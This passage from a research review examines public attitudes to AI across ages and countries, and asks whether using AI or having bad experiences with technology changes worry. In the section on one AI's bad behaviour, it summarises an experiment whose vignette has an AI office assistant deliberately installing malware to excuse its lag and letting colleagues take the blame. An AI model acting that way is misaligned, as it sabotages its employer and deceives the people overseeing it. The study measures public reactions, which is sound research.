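Sudden changes are easier to interpret than slow trends. Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose by 13 to 16 points in all four age groups. Nobody's year of birth had changed, and people had aged by less than a year, so this must have been mostly a period effect. (Pew worded its question differently in 2021, as Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) records, but the 2021 and 2022 results are nearly the same.)

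The rise among under-30s since 2021 is harder to interpret because the people in that group have changed. Those aged 18 to 29 in 2021 are now 23 to 34, and the youngest adults in the 2026 survey were 13 when Pew first asked its question. But new arrivals alone are an implausible explanation for the rise from 31% to 55%. If the people still in the group had stayed at 31%, about 89% of the 18-to-22-year-olds would have to be more concerned than excited. Many young adults must therefore have changed their minds.

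This doesn't rule out cohort effects. The same news may affect cohorts differently, and stories about AI and entry-level jobs probably matter more to a 22-year-old than to a retired person. But that difference comes from being at the start of a career in 2026, and is little evidence about the effect of having had a smartphone at 12.

### Why are some countries more hopeful?

People of similar ages in different countries can disagree about AI even when they grew up with much the same devices. In most of the 25 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), adults over 50 were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned. In Greece, 59% of the older group were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of the younger group. The gap was small in the United States, where 47% of adults under 30 were mainly concerned in Pew's domestic survey that year. Young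 Greeks and young Americans got social media and smartphones at roughly the same time, so a digital childhood can't by itself determine whether people are hopeful or worried about AI.

More recent polls have also compared countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reported the results in June. English, Posthofen and colleagues at YouGov drew on surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 Western countries, mostly conducted in late 2025. Public First and YouGov both reported net ratings for AI's effect on society.

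| Poll | What it measured | Gloomier | More hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Concern against excitement | US, Italy, Australia, Brazil, Greece | South Korea, India |
| Ipsos | Benefits, excitement and nervousness | Europe, North America | Asia, Latin America |
| Public First | Whether AI will make society better or worse | US, Canada | Nigeria, Vietnam, India, Brazil |
| English and colleagues | AI's effect on society | Britain, US | Spain, Romania |

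The United States is among the most pessimistic countries in all of these polls, but Brazil's position varies. It was among the most concerned countries in Pew's poll, where about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, and among the most positive in Public First's poll a year later. Brazilians may have changed their minds, or they may worry about AI in daily life and still expect it to improve society.

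A plausible explanation for optimism about AI in emerging economies is that recent technology has done more for people there. Someone whose first telephone, bank account and map all came with a mobile phone may associate new technology with many gains. A Canadian who already had a landline and a bank branch gained less from the same phone, and may remember mainly the distraction. The two would then judge AI by different experiences, and both could be reasoning sensibly from them.

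The polls give this idea only indirect support. Public First's results linked optimism with the expectation that AI would bring growth and opportunity. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which reports an earlier survey in 30 countries, found the most excitement where people most expected AI to help their economy, as in Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. These hopes may or may not come from experience with phones. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* found that people in emerging economies were more likely to say they had already benefited from AI, but that is experience with AI rather than with earlier technologies. About half of people in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones.

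Several comparisons fit the idea badly. In South Korea, a rich country, only 16% of people were mainly concerned about AI, the lowest figure in Pew's survey according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Supporters of the idea could attribute this to older South Koreans having seen their country grow rich partly by making electronics. Technological history is a less convincing explanation for why Spain's net rating for AI's effect on society was +20 and Britain's was −23, since both countries got the internet, smartphones and social media at similar times.

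Opinions of AI can also change faster than people's experience with earlier technologies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, using Ipsos data, shows that people in many of the 30 countries covered became more likely between 2022 and 2025 to say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Their memories of earlier technologies can't have changed much in three years.

### What else could produce the gap?

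Emerging economies tend to have younger populations, and in most countries that Pew surveyed, young people were less concerned about AI than older people. Age could therefore explain some of the difference in concern between countries such as Nigeria and Germany. Comparing people of the same age in each country would help test this. The kind of work people do may also matter, since fears about white-collar and entry-level jobs were strongest in the advanced economies that Public First surveyed.

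Trust in government is harder to assess. People who expect their government to keep AI companies in check have less reason to worry about the same product. Ipsos found that 54% of people across 30 countries trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, but that average doesn't show whether countries with more trust are also more optimistic about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries both how they felt about AI and whether they trusted their own country to regulate it, so researchers could compare each person's two answers. Even if the answers were strongly linked, it would be unclear whether trust produces optimism or contented people give favourable answers to both questions.

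Online polls can overstate optimism about AI because they miss people who are rarely online. Pew found that people who use the internet less often are more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Poorer countries have more people who are rarely online, so online polls probably make their populations look more hopeful than they are. This can't fully explain the low level of concern in India, because Pew's samples included people who use the internet less often, and still only 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited.

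People in some countries are also readier to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. This habit would raise the share agreeing that AI excites them, but it should have about the same effect on the share agreeing that AI makes them nervous. In Ipsos's 2026 results, nervousness was higher in Europe and North America, while excitement was higher in Asia and Latin America. A habit of agreeing can't produce that pattern, though it could exaggerate the gap in excitement.

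These differences may reflect people's views of AI's benefits more than their views of its risks. Melbourne Business School found that people in different countries had similar views of AI's risks and similar experience of its bad outcomes. A Nigerian and a Canadian might therefore disagree about whether AI is good overall but roughly agree on how dangerous it is.

These findings reveal little about views on loss of control, since "AI in daily life" brings to mind chatbots and job applications. English and colleagues do report a question about extinction, which YouGov asked in nine countries in the summer of 2025. Respondents could choose up to three likely causes from a list. On average 61% chose nuclear war, 40% climate change, 30% a pandemic, 14% the death of the bees and 13% robots or AI. Someone who thought AI quite likely to end humanity could still have used up all three choices on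 war, climate and disease, so English and colleagues go too far in concluding that the public seems unlikely to consider AI an existential threat. In Public First's poll a year later, loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, and many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety.

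## Are people who use more technology less worried about AI?

Age and country are only rough guides to how much technology a person has lived with, so researchers can also ask people how much they use and compare the answers with how worried they are. People who use AI tools support AI more than people who don't. The difference in worry is much smaller, and there is hardly any for some harms, such as lost jobs and lost privacy. Fewer studies look at experience with older technology, and their results conflict.

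### What technology acceptance models predict

Researchers who expect technology use to reassure people often start from the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. Suppose a hospital gives a nurse a new program for patient records. According to TAM, her response depends on how much she thinks the program will help her do her job (perceived usefulness) and how easy she thinks it will be to use (perceived ease of use). Ease of use also makes the program seem more useful, since a program that is quick to learn leaves her more time for patients. These beliefs shape her attitude to using the program, her attitude shapes her intention to use it, and her intention largely determines whether she does.

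Prior experience comes at the start of this chain. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) explain in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance* that the two beliefs depend on a set of "external factors", which include experience. If Dana has used similar programs for ten years, she will probably expect the new one to be easy, and so be more willing to use it.

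The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues published in 2003, merged TAM with seven other models. It has four main predictors. Performance expectancy and effort expectancy closely resemble TAM's usefulness and ease of use. Social influence is whether people who matter to Dana think she should use the program, and facilitating conditions are the equipment and help available to her. The first three predict her intention to use the program, and that intention and the facilitating conditions predict her actual use.

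In the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), experience changes how much some of the other predictors matter. In her first week with a new program, an employee's decision to use it may depend heavily on how hard it looks and what her manager thinks of it. After a year she knows how hard it is and has her own opinion, so both count for less. Help and equipment count for more, because experienced users know where to find them. Performance expectancy, or how useful people expect the program to be, matters about equally to new and experienced users.

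Both models predict whether Dana will use the program. Neither includes her opinion on whether such programs are dangerous to society. She could find hers useful and easy to use, and still think it very bad for patients' privacy. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a study of trust in AI among Chinese adults, similarly argues that Davis and Venkatesh designed their models with conventional technologies in mind, and not to deal with uncertainty, opacity or potential harm. Later researchers added perceived risk, but mostly as another possible reason not to adopt a product.

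Studies that reuse the models' questions have the same gap. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), employees of a US state transport department answered 16 questions, four each on usefulness, ease of use, intention and trust, before they received the AI assistant Copilot and again eight weeks later. The study can show whether Copilot met the employees' expectations, but it did not measure how dangerous they thought AI was for anyone else.

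O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults in 2021 about AI in general and six specific uses, from medical diagnosis to weapons. People who expected AI to bring benefits were more in favour of using it, but expected benefits did not explain their views on how to govern it.

### A small drop in worry and a large rise in support

Palm and colleagues' main prediction, based on TAM and related theories, was that people with experience of ChatGPT or similar tools would be less concerned about AI and more supportive of developing it. Their 2024 survey supported both parts of the prediction, but one difference was much larger than the other. Each figure below is a difference on a seven-point scale between two people who are alike on the other characteristics included in the study.

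| Difference between the two people | Worry about eight AI outcomes | Support for developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| One has used an AI writing tool | −0.26 | +0.86 |
| One is a point higher on trust in science | −0.17 | +0.22 |
| One is a point higher on caution about new AI | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| One is a point higher on leaving Silicon Valley free to innovate | −0.17 | +0.38 |

Palm and colleagues recorded use in five steps from "never" to "daily", but the first row appears to compare everyone who had used a tool with everyone who had not. The other rows describe a one-point difference on a seven-point scale. A user and a non-user therefore differ in worry by about as much as two people who are one and a half points apart on trust in science, and in support for AI by as much as two people who are four points apart on that scale.

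The most cautious people scored about 1.3 points higher on worry than the least cautious (six steps of 0.22), five times the gap between users and non-users. Few people are at the extremes, so this comparison overstates how much caution matters in practice. Still, general outlook seems to predict worry at least as well as use does. Caution was also barely related to support for AI. Many people evidently wanted AI to go ahead but also wanted scientists to understand the problems first.

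A gap of 0.26 is small given how worried people were. The average score was 4.45, between "moderately concerned" and "concerned". That average covers eight outcomes, including faked audio in an election, a robot recommending cancer treatment, and kindergarten children learning to read from robots that look like kittens. Palm and colleagues did not publish separate results for ChatGPT users on each outcome, so users may be much less worried than other people about the reading robots but no less worried about the faked audio.

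Trust in science is the survey's closest measure of how people judge earlier technology. Respondents chose whether science enables us to overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. People might choose the second answer because several inventions have disappointed them, or because they are pessimistic in general.

Age may account for part of the gap between users and non-users. Palm and colleagues asked whether age affects concern, but they published no coefficient for it. In Pew's surveys that year, older adults were more often concerned about AI than younger ones, and Palm and colleagues cite a finding that most Americans over 45 use neither text generators nor chatbots.

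### Experience with computers and the internet

Palm and colleagues asked how often people used AI, but not how often they used other technology. They cite a survey of 2,000 US adults that Zhang and Dafoe published in 2019, before the public had ChatGPT. In that survey, people who were familiar with the technology were more supportive of developing AI. People with experience of programming or computer science supported AI 0.30 standard deviations more than those without it, after allowing for age, education, income and politics. A degree in computer science or engineering made almost no further difference.

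Programmers learn how software fails, but they also tend to earn a living from software. Support for AI is also different from worry about it, as Palm and colleagues' results show. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people who had programmed rated the importance of managing biased AI in hiring about the same as people who had not.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found a similar split in 2021. They compared their public sample with 425 master's students who had just finished a course on AI. Nearly all the students had worked in computing or another technical field. They supported using AI more than the public did, but did not support regulating it more. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also cite research on other technologies in which experts were especially tolerant of risks from their own discipline. The experts' tolerance could come from better knowledge or from having chosen the discipline. In YouGov's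 survey, people who had worked in the technology industry were no less likely than others to expect technology to overtake human intelligence.

The evidence is thinner for the internet, which nearly everyone has used. In its 2024 General Social Survey, the research organisation NORC asked Americans how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. *Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Banerjee, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,074 people, 69% of whom were very or somewhat worried. Each step up a six-step scale of internet use went with 26% higher odds of being worried. For example, if 69% of people at one step were worried, about 74% would be expected to be worried at the next step up.

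This result is weak evidence until someone repeats the analysis. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 54% higher odds, so the true relation could be close to zero. Some levels of internet use had so few people that separate estimates for each level were unstable, so Banerjee instead assumed that every step between levels has the same effect. The analysis also dropped 462 of the 1,536 people who had answered the question on jobs, because other answers were missing. The paper appeared in a journal for high-school students.

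If the relation is real, people may be worried much more because of what they read on the internet than because of their own experience of using it. Banerjee suggests that people who are online more see more news about AI replacing workers. Self-rated skill at learning new software, which is closer to the experience that matters in TAM, had no significant relation to worry.

By contrast, *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) cites work by Busemeyer and colleagues in several countries, in which workers who used computers and communications technology more often saw slightly less risk to themselves from technology. Busemeyer and colleagues measured perceived risk to the worker, while NORC asked about human jobs in general. Both results could be right, because an office worker who is good with computers might feel safe and still expect many other people to be replaced.

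### Where use does not reassure

The Swiss public became less accepting of AI after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that familiarity does not reliably make people comfortable with it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares a survey of 1,514 adults in early 2022 with a survey of another 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Both surveys covered the use of AI in seven kinds of decision. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven decisions and rose significantly for none.

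The two groups were different people, so Baumann and colleagues could not tell whether those who tried ChatGPT became warier. Swiss media coverage of AI tripled, so users may have warmed to AI while the news frightened everyone else. Both questionnaires also opened with a definition of AI whose examples included Alexa and self-driving cars, and asked about AI making decisions. Most people do not use chatbots for that, so they might have learned little about it even from a good experience with one.

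Two 2026 surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center are more useful here because they divide people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it "many times" or "almost every day", and light users less often. In June and July, 1,320 US adults said what effect they expected AI to have over the next ten years.

| Share expecting a negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
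|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much less pessimistic about AI's overall effect and its effect on education, where many of them may have benefited themselves. There was no difference on jobs or privacy. The privacy result is more surprising, because heavy users often give chatbots personal details and might have been expected to stop worrying about privacy. They may still worry but use chatbots anyway. Among heavy users, 63% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users.

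These results suggest that much of the difference between users and non-users lies in their general attitude to AI. People asked about AI's "impact on the U.S." can weigh its benefits and dangers together, and users expect more benefits. In February and March, 72% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, against 31% of non-users. Someone who expects that benefit can feel better about AI overall without changing their mind about any of its dangers.

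The Chinese study, *Beyond Risk Reduction*, found that trust and awareness of risk can rise together. Interviewers visited 10,294 adults at home between October 2024 and February 2025. People who rated their own AI literacy more highly saw both more benefits and more risks in AI. So did people with a "trusting stance", a general readiness to engage with automated technology when they are unsure about it. The only kind of trust associated with seeing less risk was the belief that automated systems mean well. People who saw more risks were, if anything, slightly more willing to accept AI (a correlation of 0.11).

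The explanation offered there is "vigilant trust", the idea that people who are open to AI pay more attention to it and so notice both its benefits and its faults. That is plausible, but a habit of agreeing with survey statements would produce much of the same pattern. Respondents rated most of the statements on a scale of agreement, so this habit would raise scores for literacy, trust, benefits and risks alike. It can't fully explain the results, since the belief that systems mean well went with lower perceived risk. The main analysis also left out more than a third of the sample, who had answered "do not know" to at least one key question and probably knew AI least well.

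However, Palm and colleagues cite studies in Germany by Said and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI saw more benefits and fewer risks. The results may differ because the researchers worked in different countries, tested knowledge differently, or listed different risks.

Studies of more extreme dangers also have conflicting results. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Americans who used generative AI more were less likely to think that AI systems capable of feeling would be especially dangerous to humanity. But in a YouGov poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all Americans.

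### Worry about oneself and worry about society

Some of this disagreement comes from mixing up two kinds of worry. A translator may fear losing her own clients, or she may fear what will happen to a country where machines do most of the work. Using AI gives her good evidence about the first, because she can see how well it translates, but much less about the second.

People often judge AI's effect on workers in general very differently from its effect on themselves. In a Pew survey discussed by the Phoenix Center, a US think tank, about three in four employed adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but only about a third expected a major impact on themselves. The Phoenix Center points out that calling this wishful thinking would require knowing the workers' true risk, which nobody has yet observed. The answers are also compatible, since a technology can have a major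 impact on the workforce by changing a minority of jobs.

If use taught people that their own jobs were safe, heavy users should worry less about them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 31% of heavy users and 26% of non-users worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. This gap is weak evidence that use makes people more anxious, because 43% of the non-users were not working. Among those who were working, roughly 42% of heavy users, 39% of light users and 46% of non-users were worried. The sample included only about 110 working non-users, so none of these differences means much.

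Two other surveys also found little or no difference between users and non-users of AI. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average US worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%, whether or not they used it at work. Axios' *AI users see brighter job futures, study says* (2025) describes a poll of young Americans in which 55% saw AI as a threat to their careers, whether or not they used it, though regular users were more optimistic in general.

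### Who chooses to use AI?

Any gap in worry between users and non-users may be a selection effect, since people who expect to like AI are more likely to start using it. Worry can also keep people away from AI, and a researcher could mistake this reverse causation for evidence that use reduces worry.

Chatbot users can become less worried about AI than non-users without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 50 use chatbots, and 20 users and 20 non-users are worried about AI, so use and worry are unrelated. Over the next year, ten worried users stop using chatbots and ten non-users who aren't worried start. There are still 50 users, but only 10 of them (20%) are worried, compared with 30 of the 50 non-users (60%). A pollster who surveyed the town only then might report that using chatbots makes people less worried.

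Some disenchanted users may have stopped using AI between the two Annenberg surveys, which interviewed mostly the same people. From early spring to early summer, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Pessimism about AI's effect on the country rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users, while in the whole sample it fell only from 42% to 39%. Disenchanted users who quit would have raised the level of pessimism among non-users and lowered it among the remaining users. The groups are small enough that chance could also have produced much of the change.

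The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, so it could check whether those who stopped using AI had already been more pessimistic than those who carried on. Its published report gives only the average change across all of them and a measure of how stable their answers were. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place in the ranking.

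Statistical controls account only for differences that researchers have measured. Two people of the same age, income and education can still differ in how curious they are or whether their employer pays for AI tools. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) relates generative AI use to attitudes in a Pew sample, controlling for age, income, ideology and other characteristics. It presents the result as purely descriptive because each person answered only once.

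### What panel studies and trials add

The panel study *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed the same 114 people for more than a year, so it shows how individuals changed. Their self-reported dependence on AI rose, while their positive and negative attitudes to it both weakened. This fits the idea that people's feelings about a technology weaken as they get used to it. If so, fading worry would not mean that users had concluded AI was safe, since their enthusiasm faded too. The panel was small and had no comparison group of non-users, so other events during the study could have contributed to these changes.

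Researchers can't randomise people's past internet use, but they can deal with selection by randomly assigning chatbot use. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and were randomly assigned to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The conversations shifted their preferences for emotional support from AI even though they had not chosen it. This supports the claim that use changes what people accept, but someone can want emotional support from a chatbot and still think AI is dangerous.

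In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Everyone then answered the same questions about AI, including about its dangers.

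Those in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI "poses a serious threat to humanity" or that the government should limit some of its uses. Because the groups were assigned at random, selection can't explain these differences, which are the best evidence here that using AI makes people less worried about it.

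But using ChatGPT to edit an email or help with a cover letter gives people little evidence about whether AI threatens humanity. The participants may have become more comfortable with AI. Or, after half an hour with ChatGPT, they may have taken "AI" to mean ChatGPT and answered accordingly. Some may also have feared something much more powerful and been reassured by ChatGPT's limits, though the great majority of those who used it rated it useful.

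On average, using ChatGPT did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. But it had opposite effects on women and men when they were asked about losing their job to someone better with technology. Among women, 13% of the control group and 7% of those who used ChatGPT thought this might happen, while among men the shares were 8% and 10%. People in the ChatGPT group also became more supportive of government-funded training. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that this group saw AI as good for themselves but disruptive for others, which again separates personal worry from worry about society.

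People in the trial answered right after the tasks, so the effect may have worn off within days. All of them had already signed up for ChatGPT, although 23% said they never used it, so the results might differ for people who have avoided AI. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* adds that tools like ChatGPT were still new in 2023, and that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more capable and companies use it more.

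Being subject to an AI decision is another kind of experience, and it seems to matter less than information. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and a colleague, who hired American online workers in February 2023. They told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their task and others that a member of staff had. The first group was less satisfied and put in less effort, but several days later they were no more or less willing than the others to let algorithms decide matters such as parole or food stamps.

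The task was to read and rate eight short expert comments, about AI for some workers and about fashion for others. Workers who read mostly favourable comments about AI became more willing to use it in public decisions, and those who read about risks such as racial bias became less willing. The effect was still there days later. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes an experiment on news stories in which people tended to mistrust AI when they read about it, however much they already knew about AI or science. An algorithm managed Margalit's workers only briefly, though, and years of working for one might change people's minds in a way that a single task did not.

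## Does a bad experience with one technology make people wary of the next?

In Margalit's study, workers were annoyed by the algorithm that managed them, but several days later they thought no worse of other algorithms. When an automated system makes a serious mistake, however, people also lower their opinion of other systems, including ones with little connection to the first. Researchers have repeatedly shown this spillover among automated systems, but they have much less evidence that it crosses from one kind of technology to another, and hardly any about social media and AI.

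### From one algorithm to the next

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people, mostly about mistakes in public services. One used the true story of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, whose home care the state cut from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm used by Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The second group rated a person doing the same job.

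| What went wrong in the story | Participants | Expected error, algorithm | Expected error, person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud checks | 202 people from computing and high technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

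The gap was half to two-thirds of a point each time. The second story was about benefits in Britain, but participants still expected more errors from an algorithm in Arkansas than from a person there. People who had trained or worked in computing showed about the same gap as everyone else. In the fourth experiment, participants also took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and their scores were not significantly related to how much they generalised.

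Longoni and colleagues' explanation is that people think algorithms are much alike. Participants in the fourth experiment rated algorithms as more similar to each other than people were (5.60 against 4.46), and this accounted statistically for most of the gap in expected errors between algorithms and people. In another experiment, some participants read that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. Expected errors from an algorithm were lower in this group (4.64 against 5.28) and not significantly different from those for a person. The message nearly told participants what to answer, so some may have answered accordingly. But the gap also disappeared in an experiment where a person had the final say over the algorithm's calculation.

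These experiments compared failing algorithms with failing people, but had no group that read about no failure. Some of the gap might therefore come from a low opinion of algorithms that participants already had. Longoni and colleagues argue that people who simply distrusted algorithms would have kept distrusting them after learning that the algorithms differed.

One experiment offers a rare sign that a general view of past technology affects how people take bad news about an algorithm. Beforehand, 400 people rated their agreement with statements such as "Technology always seems to fail at the worst possible time" and one about health risks that come to light only after people have used a product. The more they agreed, the more a story about a failed algorithm put them off the next one. Their unease about technology had no significant relation to what they expected of human officials, so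 they weren't just pessimistic about everyone. This is only a correlation, though, and the statements don't show whether people formed their view of technology from their own experience.

Spillover also affected what people said they would do. In a sample of parents and pregnant women, those who read about an algorithm's mistakes were less willing to apply for family benefits that an algorithm would calculate than those who read about a human official. The difference was about one point on a seven-point scale.

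### One AI's bad behaviour

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) examines how people judge an AI that seems to misbehave on purpose, rather than one that makes an error, such as a benefits algorithm that miscalculates. Participants read about an office assistant that was either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant followed standard procedure. In the other, it deliberately downloaded malicious software to the company's computers so that the damage would excuse its falling behind, and its colleagues were blamed for poor work. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally.

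| Group that participants rated | After the neutral story | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment, 720 people) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second experiment, 684 people) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, the sabotage damaged the reputations of chatbot assistants and human assistants to a similar extent. In the second, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked about much broader groups. One bad AI still made people think worse of all AIs, but one bad human did not significantly change their view of humanity.

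"Double standard" is a slightly misleading name for this result. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act badly than humans in general. Their opinion of AIs changed more, but it started out much more favourable. Bayesian reasoners would also update in roughly this way. People have met hundreds of other people and read about many more, good and bad, so they learn almost nothing about humanity from one more dishonest human assistant. They have met few AIs, so one case can shift their view. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people lack the experience to have stable moral expectations of AIs. If they are right, a single incident should matter less as people get to know more systems.

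The story of Ezal is a small, invented case of misalignment, so it is closer to the fear of losing control of AI than a story about benefits is. But participants answered immediately after reading it, and the study did not test whether their views lasted. The analysis also excluded about 18% of the people recruited, mostly because they gave incomplete answers or failed checks, such as recalling whether the assistant was an AI.

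### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

Aviation psychologists were studying this kind of spillover by 2010, under the name "system-wide trust". *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) summarises simulator studies in which participants monitored gauges with help from automatic aids. When one aid was unreliable, participants treated the reliable ones as unreliable too. This happened with two gauges, with four, and with eight, only one of which had a faulty aid. False alarms damaged trust more than missed problems did.

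Rice and colleagues then asked 94 Americans to imagine a four-hour flight. About half read that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and that the pilot explained there was no emergency. The rest imagined an uneventful flight. Those who read about the masks trusted the plane's automation less, including the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screen, none of which had failed. The same thing happened in a study of 120 people, about half of whom imagined a rental car whose low-fuel light came on with an almost full tank.

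Age, gender, income and knowledge of automation didn't predict who lost trust in the other devices. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail. Rice and colleagues concluded that the effect appears in all kinds of people, but only about 50 participants in the first study and 60 in the second had read about a failure. Samples that small can easily miss a moderate difference between old and young, or between experts and novices.

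In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice asked 392 people in the United States and India about a fault in an airline's oxygen masks. Participants lost trust in the other devices, and also in the pilots, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. Losing trust in the maintenance manager may be sensible, since an airline that neglects its masks may neglect its landing gear too. Losing trust in the pilots is harder to justify, because they don't repair masks. The participants' emotions explained part of the effect, which suggests that they weren't only reasoning about which parts of an airline might fail for the same reason.

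### When is generalising a mistake?

One system's failure is evidence about another to the extent that both could fail for the same reason. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies build their own algorithms or buy them from various contractors, so a mistake by one state's algorithm is weak evidence about another's. Many chatbots, by contrast, run on the same few language models. If one makes up legal cases, a user has good reason to expect the same of another that uses the same model.

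People also misjudge which failures matter. *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) quotes an abstract describing experiments in which people assumed that AI finds the same tasks hard or easy as humans do. They therefore read too much into an AI's failure on an easy task or its success on a hard one. For example, a chatbot that fails a child's puzzle might still be good at tax law.

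A bad experience with AI can make people more wary of some risks and less wary of others, which matters for warnings about AI. Someone who watches a chatbot fail at a simple sum may trust it less and, for the same reason, find it harder to believe that AI could ever escape human control. Most of the experiments on spillover measured whether people expected mistakes, so a participant could leave more worried about errors in benefits payments and less worried about superhuman AI. Only Manoli and colleagues asked about bad conduct, and they didn't ask about catastrophe.

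Real bad experiences with AI may also produce fairly specific worries. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, people who reported more frequent unpleasant encounters with AI were more anxious about sociotechnical blindness, psychologists' term for people's poor understanding of AI systems and their effects on society (correlation 0.24). They were not detectably more anxious about learning to use AI or losing work to it.

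### From genetically modified food to nanotechnology

Many specialists expected dislike of genetically modified (GM) food to spread to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across, even though the two have little in common physically. In *Factors influencing societal response of nanotechnology*, researchers interviewed 17 experts in north-west Europe, and 15 of them made the comparison with GM food themselves when they discussed nanotechnology in food and pesticides.

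Some evidence from food suggests that it does. NTU Singapore's *Holders of unfavourable attitudes towards genetically modified food* (2020) describes a survey of 1,000 adults in Singapore. Nearly a third found GM food unappealing, and they were likely to feel the same about food with nano-sized additives that improve its taste, nutrition or shelf life. A review of earlier studies, *Consumer acceptance of and willingness to pay for food nanotechnology*, suggests how this might happen. Consumers who were unsure about nanotechnology fell back on "reference points" they already had, which may have included GM food. Those who disliked GM food may therefore have been wary of nanotechnology because they grouped the two together.

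Outside food, the evidence is weaker. Ineichen, Biller-Andorno and Deplazes-Zemp (2017), in *Image of Synthetic Biology and Nanotechnology*, asked Swiss university students for their spontaneous associations with several technologies. The associations were least favourable for farm biotechnology and most favourable for nanotechnology, although the students also thought nanotechnology could do a lot of harm. Their dislike of modified crops had evidently not carried over to nanotechnology. The National Science Board's *The Relationship between General and Specific Attitudes about S&T* (2018) concludes that Americans' general attitudes to science and technology are at best weakly associated with their attitudes to specific issues.

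Spillover between technologies seems to depend on how similar they are, as one would expect if people carry over a feeling from one technology to another rather than weigh the whole record of past inventions. But even the result in Singapore doesn't show that one attitude caused the other. The review of consumer studies found that people who preferred "natural" processing saw more risk in food nanotechnology. That preference could make people dislike both products without any spillover between them.

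GM food is also an imperfect model for social media, because most people who dislike GM food can't point to a bad experience with it. Their opinion often comes from campaigns and the news, whereas a parent who has watched a child struggle with Instagram has something more like evidence.

### After a nuclear accident

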